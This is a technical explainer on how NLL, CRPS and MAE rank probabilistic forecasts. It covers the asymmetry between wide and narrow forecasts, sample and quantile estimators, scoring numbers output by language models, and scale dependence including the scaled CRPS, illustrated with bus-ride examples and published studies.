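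If the truth is normal, a normal forecast with the correct centre has to be more than three times too narrow to score as badly on CRPS as one that is twice as wide as it should be. Even a point forecast at the true centre scores better than any normal forecast that is more than $2\sqrt2$ (about 2.83) times too wide.

For normal distributions, NLL favours the wide forecast. The excess NLL of the narrow forecast minus that of the wide one is

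$$\tfrac12\Big(\sigma^2 - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big) - 2\log\sigma.$$

When outcomes are normal and the forecast mean is correct, NLL penalizes a normal forecast that is too narrow by a factor $\sigma > 1$ more than one that is too wide by the same factor. The difference in expected NLL is $(\sigma^2 - \sigma^{-2})/2 - 2\ln\sigma$. It is zero at $\sigma = 1$, and its slope, $(\sigma^2-1)^2/\sigma^3$, is positive for every larger $\sigma$. For example, a forecast with half the true standard deviation has the same expected NLL as one with about 3.55 times the true standard deviation.

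Buchweitz and colleagues prove that when a forecast has the wrong scale, NLL favours too much spread over too little if the distribution is normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull or gamma. It treats the two errors equally for the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, and favours too little spread for the inverse gamma.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) proves that a smooth one-to-one change of variable leaves the NLL difference between two models unchanged, which helps explain the inverse gamma case. If ride times follow a gamma distribution, speeds over a fixed distance follow an inverse gamma distribution, and a forecast that doubles the times halves the speeds. NLL favours the forecast with doubled times over the one with halved times, so it must favour the same forecast when both forecasts are expressed as speeds.

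Counts are another exception. If daily orders follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 10, a forecast with an average of 5 has an excess NLL of 1.93, and one with an average of 20 has an excess NLL of 3.07. So it would be wrong to conclude that NLL generally favors wide forecasts, and Du warns against reading the normal example that way.

The CRPS result also depends on comparing standard deviations that are wrong by the same factor. If they are wrong by the same amount instead, the wider forecast wins. When the true standard deviation is 1, a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5 has an expected CRPS of 0.592, against 0.610 for one with 0.5. In *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, Machete (2012) uses a third comparison, adding an error curve to the true density to get one forecast and subtracting the same curve to get the other. CRPS gives both forecasts the same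 score, because its excess over the true distribution's score is the squared gap between cumulative distributions, and squaring removes the sign.

NLL does distinguish between Machete's two forecasts, and the simplest example is a yes-or-no event. Suppose the true chance that a ride takes at most 12 minutes is 80%. Forecasts of 70% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, but their expected log losses are 0.526 and 0.545, so the more cautious forecast ranks first. Machete proves that NLL also favours the more cautious forecast for densities, under certain conditions on the shapes of the true density and the error. He finds that CRPS scores his two forecasts equally, while Buchweitz and colleagues find that it favours narrow forecasts. Both are correct, because the two papers use different definitions of an equal error.

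Buchweitz and colleagues show that CRPS gives the same penalty for shifting a forecast up or down by the same distance, and that NLL does so if the true distribution is symmetric. Waiting times at a bus stop are usually not symmetric. If waits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes, shifting an otherwise correct forecast by one minute in either direction adds 0.094 minutes to the expected CRPS. The downward shift adds 0.2 to the expected NLL, but the upward shift makes it infinite, because the forecast then gives zero density to waits of less than a minute.

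### Rankings that changed on real forecasts

Buchweitz and colleagues looked for these effects in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of weekly deaths in each US state from dozens of teams. They used forecasts made one to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and March 2023. The teams had submitted quantiles, so the researchers joined these into densities with exponential tails to compute NLL.

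For every state, date and horizon, they ranked the teams and divided each rank by the number of teams that took part. They then averaged these standardised ranks for each of ten teams that had scored well in an earlier evaluation. Averaging ranks keeps one very large NLL from deciding a team's position.

| Team | Place on NLL | Place on CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 2 | 4 |
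| Karlen-pypm | 3 | 3 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 4 | 8 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 5 | 7 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 6 | 2 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 7 | 9 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 8 | 5 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 9 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 10 | 10 |

The same teams came first and last in both rankings, but seven of the ten teams moved by at least two places. The researchers also ranked the teams by the variance of their forecasts. The four teams with the widest forecasts each ranked at least as high on NLL as on CRPS, and two places higher on average. The four with the narrowest forecasts each ranked at least as high on CRPS as on NLL, and 1.75 places higher on average.

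They repeated the exercise on the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales for many products, levels of aggregation and horizons. Again, teams with wide forecasts ranked higher on NLL and teams with narrow forecasts ranked higher on CRPS. The organisers published forecasts only from the 50 best teams, judged by a scaled quantile loss closely related to CRPS, so teams that would have ranked high on NLL may be missing from the data.

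Neither re-ranking shows whether the wide forecasts were too wide, because nobody knows the true distribution of deaths or sales. An experiment with climate models comes closer, because it compared each model's distribution of summer temperature maxima with the observed one. It used 30 models for 1950 to 2014 and made the comparison at 3,055 points on a world grid. The researchers first shifted every model's distribution to the observed mean, leaving only errors of spread and shape. Where a model was too wide by some factor, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average Cramér divergence improved for all 30 models. Where a model was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, and the average Kullback-Leibler divergence improved for all 30. This happened even though the theorems don't strictly cover this case, since the models and the observations had different shapes.

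### Hedging against a change

Under a proper score, a forecaster who is certain of the distribution has no reason to hedge by reporting a different one to protect the score. Buchweitz and colleagues ask what happens if the forecaster suspects the distribution may change.

Their forecaster knows the past distribution perfectly. The future distribution has the same shape, but its spread may differ, and a change by any factor is as likely as a change by its inverse. The forecaster can adjust the spread but not the shape. Honestly reporting the past distribution is then generally not the best choice.

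Suppose ride times have followed a normal distribution with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 2, and next month the standard deviation will be either 4 or 1 with equal chance. Among normal forecasts, expected NLL is lowest at a standard deviation of 2.92, the square root of the average future variance. Widening the forecast from 2 to 2.92 lowers expected NLL from 2.67 to 2.49. Expected CRPS is lowest at 2.29, and widening to that value lowers it only from 1.548 to 1.544. Both scores reward a wider forecast here, but NLL rewards much more widening and improves more from it.

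CRPS favours narrow forecasts over wide ones when the truth is fixed, but it rewards widening here because the forecast is fixed and the truth varies. A forecast with a spread of 2 minutes has twice as much excess CRPS if the true spread is 4 minutes as if it is 1, so widening it slightly improves the expected score. This reasoning is only a guide, since Buchweitz and colleagues show that the direction of the best hedge under CRPS depends on the shape of the distribution. They find that both scores reward widening for exponential distributions too.

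The true distribution of next month's rides is an equal mixture of Normal(10, 4) and Normal(10, 1). A forecaster who knew the odds and reported that mixture would do better than one who reported any single normal distribution, so the result is consistent with propriety.

### What one surprise costs

The scores differ most on outcomes far from the forecast. For a forecast of Normal(0, 1), the penalties grow like this:

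| Outcome | Absolute error | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.44 | 5.42 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.44 | 18.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.44 | 50.92 |

When the outcome is far from the center of a normal forecast, CRPS is about the distance minus a constant, so it grows as fast as the absolute error. NLL grows with the square of the distance because the normal distribution has thin tails. For a Laplace forecast, whose density falls off more slowly, NLL grows in proportion to the distance. Any forecast that gives zero density to the actual outcome has an infinite NLL. If an app spreads its probability evenly between 5 and 15 minutes, a single 16-minute ride makes its average NLL infinite, however well it did on a thousand others. Its CRPS for that ride is 4.33 minutes.

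Rare events can therefore reorder models on NLL and leave CRPS alone. Let one ride in 300 be a breakdown that takes 30 minutes, and let the rest follow Normal(10, 2). A forecast of Normal(10, 2) has an average CRPS of 1.188 and beats Normal(10, 2.4), which has 1.197. On NLL the wider forecast wins, with 2.26 against 2.28, although it is worse on 299 rides in 300 taken together. The breakdown costs the narrower forecast 51.6 and the wider one 36.5, and that difference outweighs the rest. (Such cases also make an average NLL noisy in a small sample.)

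Du thinks NLL's severe penalty is justified. The economist Reinhard Selten had objected that the score treats a forecast of zero probability for a very unlikely event as "an unforgivable sin". Du answers that a forecaster who reports zero is calling an improbable event impossible. An insurer who believed that forecast would charge nothing to cover the event. Du thinks the forecaster should instead assign it a small probability that reflects doubts about the model.

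He objects that CRPS, although it uses the whole distribution, can reward a forecast that gave almost no probability to what happened. He shows this with forecasts that have two peaks. Suppose one bus app says a ride will take about 5 or about 15 minutes, and another says about 10 or about 20. Both apps give their two times equal chances, with a standard deviation of half a minute around each. If the ride takes 10 minutes, the first app gets the better CRPS, 2.36 against 2.56, because its median is exactly 10. Its NLL is much worse, 50.2 against 0.92.

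Du considers such results bad advice for decisions, but that depends on the decision. Both times predicted by the 5-or-15 app were about five minutes off, while the other app gave half its probability to a ride ten minutes longer than the real one. A rider whose losses grow with each minute of error has little reason to prefer either app, and their CRPS values are close. Someone who has to prepare for every possible event would want the app that gave some probability to a 10-minute ride. The example also covers only one outcome. If ride times followed either app's distribution, that app would do better on average under both scores.

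Du also objects that CRPS can rank the same forecasts differently when they are converted to another quantity. Wind power varies with the cube of wind speed. In his example, the CRPS ranking of two wind speed forecasts reverses at an outcome of 11.5, but when he converts the forecasts to power, it reverses at the equivalent of about 11.9. For outcomes between those two speeds, the winner depends on whether the user scores speed or power. NLL gives the same winner either way. Du concludes that every evaluation of forecast distributions should include NLL.

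Machete also defends NLL against the complaint about zero probabilities, arguing that assigning zero to something possible is bad practice anyway. He values NLL because it exposes overconfident forecasts. But he doesn't recommend it for every purpose, because choosing a score means choosing which errors to prefer. He would use NLL for seasonal forecasts of drought in the UK, since water companies that underestimate a rare drought may fail to restrict use in time. For inflation he worries about the opposite error, because exaggerating the chance of extreme inflation could cause panic buying, so he prefers the spherical score. That score divides the density at the outcome by a measure of how concentrated the whole forecast is, and in his comparisons it favours the less uncertain of two equally wrong forecasts.

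## Computing the scores from what models output

The bus apps so far output exact distributions, such as Normal(10, 2), and the formulas for NLL and CRPS apply to those directly. Many real models output something else, such as 50 simulated values, nine quantiles or a number spelled out in digits. An evaluator has to convert that output before scoring it, and the conversion can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models.

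| Output | MAE | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a distribution | yes, from the median | yes | yes, if the distribution has a density |
| Samples | yes, from the sample median | yes, with an estimator | only after someone fits a density |
| Quantiles | yes, if they include level 0.5 | approximately, from the pinball losses | only after someone fills in the gaps and tails |
| Histogram | yes, from the median | yes | yes, if every bin has some width |
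| Probabilities of exact values | yes, from the median | yes | only against models that output the same kind of probability |
| One number | yes | equals the absolute error | no |

### CRPS from samples

Suppose a model returns $M$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_M$. The standard estimator takes the expectation form of CRPS and replaces both averages with averages over the samples:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k}|x_k - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|x_k - x_l|.$$

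The "fair" estimator divides the double sum by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$. For samples of 8, 10 and 12 minutes and a ride that took 13 minutes, the samples are on average 3 minutes from the outcome, and the double sum is 16. The standard estimator gives 3 − 16/18 = 2.11 and the fair one gives 3 − 16/12 = 1.67.

The difference comes from the $M$ terms of the double sum that pair a sample with itself. Their distance is always 0, so the standard estimator underestimates the average distance between two draws by a factor of $1 - 1/M$. It therefore subtracts too little, and on average the score is too high by

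$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the forecast, which is a strong form of calibration, $\mathbb{E}|X-y|$ averages $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$. The true CRPS is then $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, and the standard estimator inflates it on average by a fraction of exactly $1/M$, or 10% with 10 samples and 2% with 50.

This is enough to reverse a ranking. If ride times follow Normal(10, 2), an app that returns 10 samples from that same distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.24. An app that returns 100 samples from Normal(10, 3), which is 50% too wide, scores better, at 1.20. With the fair estimator, the expected scores are 1.13 and 1.18, and the correct app ranks first.

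Roberts (2026) notes in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* that the standard estimator also rewards overconfidence. With 10 samples per ride, the app would get its best expected score by drawing from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.65 minutes instead of the true 2.

### When the fair estimator is unfair

The standard estimator is the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives each of the $M$ samples a probability of $1/M$. It is the right score for users who receive only those samples. The fair estimator predicts the score the model would get with infinitely many samples, but only if the samples are independent draws from one distribution.

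Dependent samples can break it completely. Consider an app that returns the two samples 0 and 100 minutes for every ride. For any ride in between, the average distance to the outcome is 50, and the fair estimator subtracts 50. The app gets a perfect score of 0. (The standard estimator gives it 25.)

Roberts describes a less obvious case, in which a correction step adjusts every sample using the average of all of them. In his simplified model, the samples already match the observations statistically before the correction. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather vary equally, his formula shows that the adjustment with the best fair CRPS increases the spread of 10 samples around their average by 23% and more than doubles the spread of three. This adjustment improves the fair score but makes the forecast too wide.

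For this reason some weather modellers keep the standard estimator. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, explains that the model's forecasts start from a limited set of estimates of the current weather. Forecasts with more samples would reuse those starting points, which the fair estimator doesn't account for. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) also keeps the standard estimator, because its samples are not independent and because that estimator reflects what users would receive. The exception is a physics-based baseline that lacked its full 51 samples. The paper notes that the two estimators differ little at around 50 samples.

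Another solution is to give every model the same number of samples, but the scores then depend on how the larger sets are reduced. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compared forecasts of 200 samples with a benchmark that had 10, and replaced the 200 samples with 10 of their quantiles to preserve the shape of the distribution. For a correct normal forecast, ten evenly spaced quantiles raise the CRPS by only 0.7%, while ten random draws raise it by 10%. If the benchmark's 10 samples behave like random draws, this method favours the forecasts that started with 200. Picking 10 of the 200 samples at random would have avoided this bias.

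### NLL from samples

A list of samples has no density, so computing NLL requires fitting one to the samples. The simplest choice is a normal distribution with the samples' mean and standard deviation. The resulting NLL depends on the quality of both the model and the fit.

Even when the model's true distribution is normal, the fit makes the score worse. By chance, a small sample often has too small a standard deviation, and NLL divides the squared miss by its square. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (another name for NLL), worked out the size of the effect. For a calibrated forecast, the expected increase in NLL is

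$$\tfrac12\Big[\psi\big(\tfrac{M-1}{2}\big) - \log\tfrac{M-1}{2}\Big] + \frac{1}{M-3} + \frac{M-1}{2M(M-3)},$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which most scientific software can compute. The formula needs at least four samples. For rides that follow Normal(10, 2), a model that samples from exactly this distribution gets these expected scores:

| Samples | CRPS, standard estimator | NLL, normal fit |
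|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 2.26 |
| 50 | 1.15 | 2.13 |
| 800 | 1.13 | 2.11 |
| Exact distribution | 1.13 | 2.11 |

The forecast with double the true spread had an NLL of 2.43 when scored exactly. It would beat the correct model if that model returned only five samples.

With only 10 samples, the standard CRPS is lowest for draws that are too narrow, as shown above, while the fitted NLL is lowest for draws that are too wide, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.27.

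Siegert and colleagues derive a corrected score that removes the bias by multiplying the squared-miss term by $(M-3)/(M-1)$ and subtracting a constant that depends only on $M$. In their test on forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1981 to 2010, the uncorrected NLL could rank a large set of temperatures from past summers above a smaller set of simulations from a physical climate model. The corrected score ranked the physical model better on average, whatever the number of samples. The correction assumes independent samples from a normal distribution and doesn't apply to densities built in other ways.

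The normal fit distorts the score more when the model's distribution isn't normal. For example, the app that predicts about 5 or about 15 minutes has a standard deviation of half a minute around each, but a normal fit to its samples has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 5. If the ride takes 5 minutes, as the app predicted it might, the NLL rises from 0.92 under the app's own density to 3.03 under the fit. If the ride takes 10 minutes, which the app gave almost no probability, the NLL falls from 50.2 to 2.53.

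Biggs and Willis (*LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, 2026) used a normal fit to compare four methods, two of which predict numbers with a language model alone. They drew 800 samples from three methods and 80 from the fourth, which is slower. The unequal sample sizes hardly matter, because using 80 samples inflates a calibrated forecast's CRPS by 1.25%, and the gaps between the slow method and the others are far larger.

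If all samples agree, their standard deviation is 0 and the NLL is undefined, so Biggs and Willis set a minimum standard deviation of 0.001. The choice of minimum can greatly change the NLL. If all samples agree and the outcome is 0.02 away, the NLL is 194 with a minimum of 0.001 but −1.69 with a minimum of 0.01.

In their results, MAE, CRPS and NLL rank the four methods the same way on each of the three tasks with reported scores. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the normal fit reduces every forecast to a mean and a standard deviation before NLL is computed.

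### Quantiles and histograms

The average pinball loss over a model's quantiles gives an approximate CRPS, which is comparable between models only if they all use the same quantile levels. Computing NLL requires an assumption about how the probability is spread between the quantiles and beyond the outermost ones.

When a model reports only quantiles, its NLL depends most on how the evaluator fills in the tails. Suppose an app reports the nine deciles of Normal(10, 2) for a ride time in minutes. The highest is 12.56, so a 13-minute ride falls in the top 10%, where the app gives no further information. If the evaluator spreads that 10% evenly from 12.56 to 15 minutes, the NLL is 3.19. Spreading it up to 20 minutes gives 4.31, while the full normal distribution would give 2.74. A 16-minute ride has an infinite NLL under the first choice and 4.31 under the second.

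Histograms are simpler, because the density in a bin is its probability divided by its width. This calculation fails when a bin has zero width, for example when a model predicts the same value for several quantiles.

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) is a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data. Its models output histograms, quantiles, samples or densities, and it converts all of these to histograms. For scores that need a density, it smooths the forecast by drawing a rising curve through the cumulative distribution and cutting the curve into bins of equal width. It computes CRPS from the original forecasts, without smoothing.

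The smoothing makes the density finite, but the density's value depends on the bin width. If a model gives a 30% chance to exactly 10 minutes, and the smoothing spreads this over a bin one minute wide, a 10-minute ride has an NLL of 1.20. With a bin of 0.1 minutes the NLL is −1.10, and with 0.01 minutes it is −3.40. Each further tenfold reduction lowers it by another 2.30, without limit. Narrow bins therefore favor models that predict exact values over models with smooth distributions, whose scores barely change.

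Outcomes outside the histogram's range create the opposite problem, an infinite NLL. Dropping those cases would remove a model's worst errors from the score. One remedy is to mix every forecast with a small share of a very wide distribution. If the app that spreads its probability evenly between 5 and 15 minutes instead spreads 1% of it evenly over 0 to 60 minutes, a 16-minute ride has an NLL of 8.70, and the NLL for rides between 5 and 15 minutes rises by only 0.008. The size of the penalty depends on the share and the width, so the evaluator has to fix both before seeing the results.

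A second remedy is to use a different score, such as the density power divergence, which Landsgesell and colleagues include. It approaches NLL as its parameter $\beta$ goes to 0. At $\beta = 0.01$, an outcome with zero density scores about 101 worse than one with a density of 1, so the penalty for a single such case can be large but is finite.

### Exact values and number tokens

Some quantities, such as daily orders, take exact values. One model might give exactly 10 orders a probability of 12.5%, while a normal forecast gives 10 orders a density, and the two numbers are not comparable. If a model is certain of 10 orders and is right, its NLL is 0, the best possible for a probability. A normal forecast with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1 gets a better NLL of −1.38 for the same outcome, although it is less certain.

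*Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks* (Young, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of model on counts, such as the number of people in a photo, and for this reason used CRPS and left out NLL. Another solution is to convert the densities into probabilities. The normal forecast's chance of a value between 9.5 and 10.5 is almost exactly 1, so its NLL becomes almost exactly 0 too.

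The problem can be extreme in hospital data. *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (Roesler, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many of the 90 days after surgery a patient spends alive and at home. The maximum is 89, which 21.3% of the patients in the test data reached. The model spreads the probability of exactly 89 over the last 0.0001 days. A forecast that put 21.3% there would have an NLL of about −7.7 for each patient who reached 89. Spreading the same probability over 0.01 days would change that NLL to −3.1, but CRPS would barely change.

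CRPS also let them compare this model with one that outputs a single number. The two models had similar MAEs, 3.86 and 3.92 days, but their CRPS values were 2.95 and 3.92 days. The gap in CRPS mostly reflects the benefit of outputting a distribution rather than a single number.

Language models also produce exact values, because they write numbers as digits. An evaluator can turn these into a forecast by asking for the number many times and treating the answers as samples, or by reading off the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

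Biggs and Willis used both. For the second, they listed every allowed value, such as each tenth between 405 and 430 for carbon dioxide concentration in parts per million. For each value, they added up the log-probabilities of its tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces one at a time), including a line break at the end. Without the line break, the probability of "41" would include longer numbers that start the same way, such as "414.6". They then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

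The language model gives probabilities of exact values, which must be converted to densities before their NLL can be compared with that of a density. Dividing each probability by the step between neighbouring values, here 0.1, does this. If the model gives 5% to the right value, the NLL is 3.00 before the conversion and 0.69 after it. Without the conversion, the language model would look worse by 2.30 on every prediction, or by 4.61 if the numbers had two decimal places. Biggs and Willis avoided the problem by drawing samples from the probabilities and applying the same normal fit to all four methods, but this discards the detail in the language model's distribution.

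### Which number to score with MAE

The median minimises expected MAE, but published studies don't all use it. Roesler and colleagues score the median, Biggs and Willis score the mean of the samples, and Young and colleagues score the mode, the most probable value.

The choice matters for a skewed distribution but not for a symmetric one with a single peak. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a quantity follows a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 1, meaning that its logarithm follows Normal(0, 1).

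| Point taken from the correct forecast | Value | Expected MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.000 | 1.126 |
| Mean | 1.649 | 1.263 |
| Mode | 0.368 | 1.323 |

The same perfect forecast has a 12% higher MAE when scored by its mean instead of its median, and 17% higher when scored by its mode. A rival whose distribution is shifted to put its median 35% too high has an MAE of 1.169 when scored by that median, which beats the perfect forecast scored by its mean. The perfect forecast's CRPS is 0.858 in all three cases, because CRPS doesn't depend on which point the evaluator picks.

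When a model outputs samples, the number of draws also affects its MAE. For a correct normal forecast, the median of 10 samples has an MAE about 7% higher than the exact median, and the mean of 10 samples about 5% higher. So with few samples and a symmetric distribution, the sample mean can be a better estimate of the median than the sample median.

The worst case is a single sample, such as one answer from a language model that chooses its words with some randomness. If the model's distribution is correct and normal, that answer's MAE is 41% higher than the median's. Comparing the answer with another model's median would therefore understate the accuracy of the language model's distribution.

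### Checks before comparing scores

- **Samples.** Give every model the same number, drawn the same way. If that is impossible, use the fair CRPS, but only for independent samples.
- **Point forecasts.** Take the median from every model for MAE, and state how it was obtained.
- **Densities.** Apply one fitting or smoothing method to all models, then repeat the NLL comparison with a different bin width or minimum spread. If the order changes, the method is deciding the ranking.
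- **Infinite NLL.** Choose the remedy in advance, apply it to every model, and report how many cases needed it.

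## Averaging over cases and datasets of different scale

NLL, CRPS and MAE give cases different weights in the average. MAE and CRPS are in the units of the outcome, so cases with large values or large uncertainty make up most of the average. Differences in NLL between models don't depend on the units. This difference in weighting alone can reverse the ranking of two models, even when every forecast is calibrated.

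### Short routes and long routes

Suppose half of all bus rides are on short routes, where ride times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and half are on long routes, where the standard deviation is 4 minutes. App 1 has data on town traffic, which cuts the standard deviation of its forecasts on short routes to 1 minute. App 2 has data on the motorway, which cuts the standard deviation of its forecasts on long routes to 2.5 minutes. Forecasts are normal, and given the data an app has, ride times follow the distribution it forecasts. A forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ then has an expected MAE of $0.798\,\sigma$, an expected CRPS of $0.564\,\sigma$ and an expected NLL of $\log\sigma + 1.419$.

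| | Spread, short routes | Spread, long routes | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | MAE | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
| App 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.24 | 1.80 | 1.27 | 2.22 |

MAE and CRPS favour App 2, and NLL favours App 1. The first two are proportional to the spread, so their averages follow the arithmetic mean of the spreads. NLL contains the logarithm of the spread, and an average of logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. The motorway data removes 1.5 minutes of spread and the town data only 1 minute, but the town data halves the spread while the motorway data cuts it by 37.5%. CRPS counts the minutes and NLL counts the proportions. (This has nothing to do with how the scores treat forecasts that are too wide or too narrow, because here every spread is right.)

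Now suppose the bus company records short rides in seconds and long rides in minutes. App 1's average CRPS becomes 18.1 and App 2's becomes 34.6, so App 1 ranks first by a wide margin. The NLL of both apps rises by 2.05, so the gap between them stays at 0.11. The bus company could use one unit throughout, but some comparisons have no common unit. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, evaluated 6,761 expert forecasts from 49 studies in many fields. They point out that measures of spread can't be compared between a variable in metres and one in micrograms per cubic metre, and they introduce a scale-invariant version of CRPS for this reason.

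Within one unit, neither order is wrong. If every minute of error costs the same on every route, App 2 is the better choice.

### Scale dependence

Bolin and Wallin (2019) define this effect precisely in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. They consider a forecast whose centre and spread are slightly wrong, by amounts proportional to the true spread. A score is locally scale invariant if the forecast's excess score, meaning how much worse it scores than the true distribution, doesn't depend on the true spread. They prove that NLL is locally scale invariant. The excess grows in proportion to the spread for CRPS and MAE, and with the square of the spread for squared error. For example, a normal forecast whose centre is half a standard deviation too high has an excess CRPS of 0.07 minutes if the standard deviation is 1 minute and 0.28 minutes if it is 4 minutes.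 Its excess NLL is 0.125 in both cases.

The definition applies only to the excess, so a perfect forecast's score can still depend on its spread. If it didn't, App 1 would get no credit for halving its uncertainty.

Their first example has two variables with true standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. A model that doubles the spread of the first variable has an excess CRPS of 0.009. A model that makes the second variable's spread 30% too wide has an excess of 0.011, so CRPS ranks the model with the much larger relative error first. The NLL excesses are 0.32 and 0.06, which reverses the ranking. The same thing happens when an evaluator hides each of a set of irregularly spaced measurements in turn and predicts it from the others. Isolated locations are the hardest to predict, so they dominate the average CRPS.

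Scale dependence can also mean that a measure needs more data to identify the better model. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 values each, with volatility that drifted up and down, and compared the true model with models whose volatility parameter was slightly wrong. NLL picked the true model considerably more often than CRPS. With enough data both would always pick it, but the few most volatile stretches influenced CRPS so much that chance decided more of its comparisons.

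A few cases with high expected counts can account for much of the average CRPS. For a regression model of daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the 20 or so segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS.

### The scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin's remedy is the scaled CRPS. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it reads

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F, y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|} + \tfrac12 \log \mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

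where $X$ and $X'$ are again independent draws from the forecast. The fraction measures the miss relative to the forecast's own spread. On its own it would reward very wide forecasts, and the logarithm penalizes those.

The score is proper, and the argument is short. Let $c(F) = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, the average CRPS that $F$ would get if it were the truth. Apart from a constant, twice the scaled CRPS is

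$$\frac{\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)}{c(F)} + \log c(F).$$

If outcomes follow $G$, the expected CRPS of $F$ is at least $c(G)$, because CRPS is proper. The expected value of the whole expression is therefore at least $c(G)/c(F) + \log c(F)$. This bound is lowest when $c(F) = c(G)$, and $F = G$ attains this minimum.

The scaled CRPS is 1.41 for App 1 and 1.46 for App 2, so it ranks the two bus apps in the same order as NLL. In the Stockholm data, the scaled CRPS depended much less on the busiest streets.

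In another of the paper's examples, one model forecasts Normal(0, 0.01) for one variable and Normal(5, 0.8) for another. A rival forecasts Normal(0, 0.1) and Normal(4.9, 0.85). The outcomes are 0 and 0.5, so both models miss the second variable badly. CRPS and NLL rank the rival narrowly first, because they penalise its miss on the second variable slightly less. The scaled CRPS ranks the original model first, at 1.70 against 2.09, because its forecast for the first variable was much sharper. Bolin and Wallin consider this the sensible choice. But a single outcome exactly at the centre can't confirm a spread as small as 0.01. If the first outcome had been 0.05, the scaled CRPS would have ranked the rival first, at 2.13 against 3.56.

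A drawback of the scaled CRPS is that it brings back some of NLL's heavy penalty for overconfident forecasts, although the penalty grows with the distance of the miss and not with its square. For a 13-minute ride, Normal(10, 2) has a scaled CRPS of 1.79 and Normal(10, 0.1) has 25.5, while their ordinary CRPS values are 1.99 and 2.94. The scaled CRPS also can't score a point forecast, or a model whose samples are all identical, because $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$ is then zero. Ordinary CRPS can score both. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, which the user then has to choose.

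Capping all distances at a fixed value makes either score robust to outliers, because one extreme outcome can then add only a limited amount. But a fixed cap equals a different number of standard deviations in cases of different scale, so the capped scores are no longer locally scale invariant. According to King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, Bolin and Wallin conjecture that no score can be both robust and locally scale invariant. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends their idea of local scale invariance to the tails, for uses such as extreme rainfall at many locations.

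A user may also want scale dependence. Bolin and Wallin's example is a model that predicts disease cases by county. A locally scale-invariant score would give a person in a small county more influence than a person in a large one.

### Scoring logarithms

Epidemics combine both problems, because countries differ greatly in size and a wave can multiply case numbers within weeks. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before computing CRPS. For a point forecast $\hat y$, the score becomes

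$$|\log y - \log \hat y| = \Big|\log\frac{y}{\hat y}\Big|,$$

which depends only on the ratio. A forecast of 100 cases when 200 occur scores 0.69, and so does a forecast of 100,000 when 200,000 occur. On the natural scale, the second error is a thousand times larger.

If cases grow exponentially from a known starting point for $t$ weeks, the score is also $t$ times the error in the average weekly growth rate. On the natural scale, overestimating growth gives a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. If the growth rate is wrong by 0.1 a week over four weeks, the error from overestimating is 49% larger.

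Taking logarithms evens out the influence of large and small targets if the spread is proportional to the expected value. Suppose short bus rides take 10 minutes on average and long ones 40, so that spreads of 1 and 4 minutes are both 10%. On the log scale, App 1 then has a CRPS of about 0.057 and App 2 about 0.076, the reverse of their order on the natural scale.

Bosse and colleagues tested the idea on the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using seven models that forecast weekly cases and deaths in 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. On the natural scale, doubling the predicted number raised the CRPS by about 80%. On the log scale, the CRPS hardly depended on the predicted number, though it was slightly higher for small numbers.

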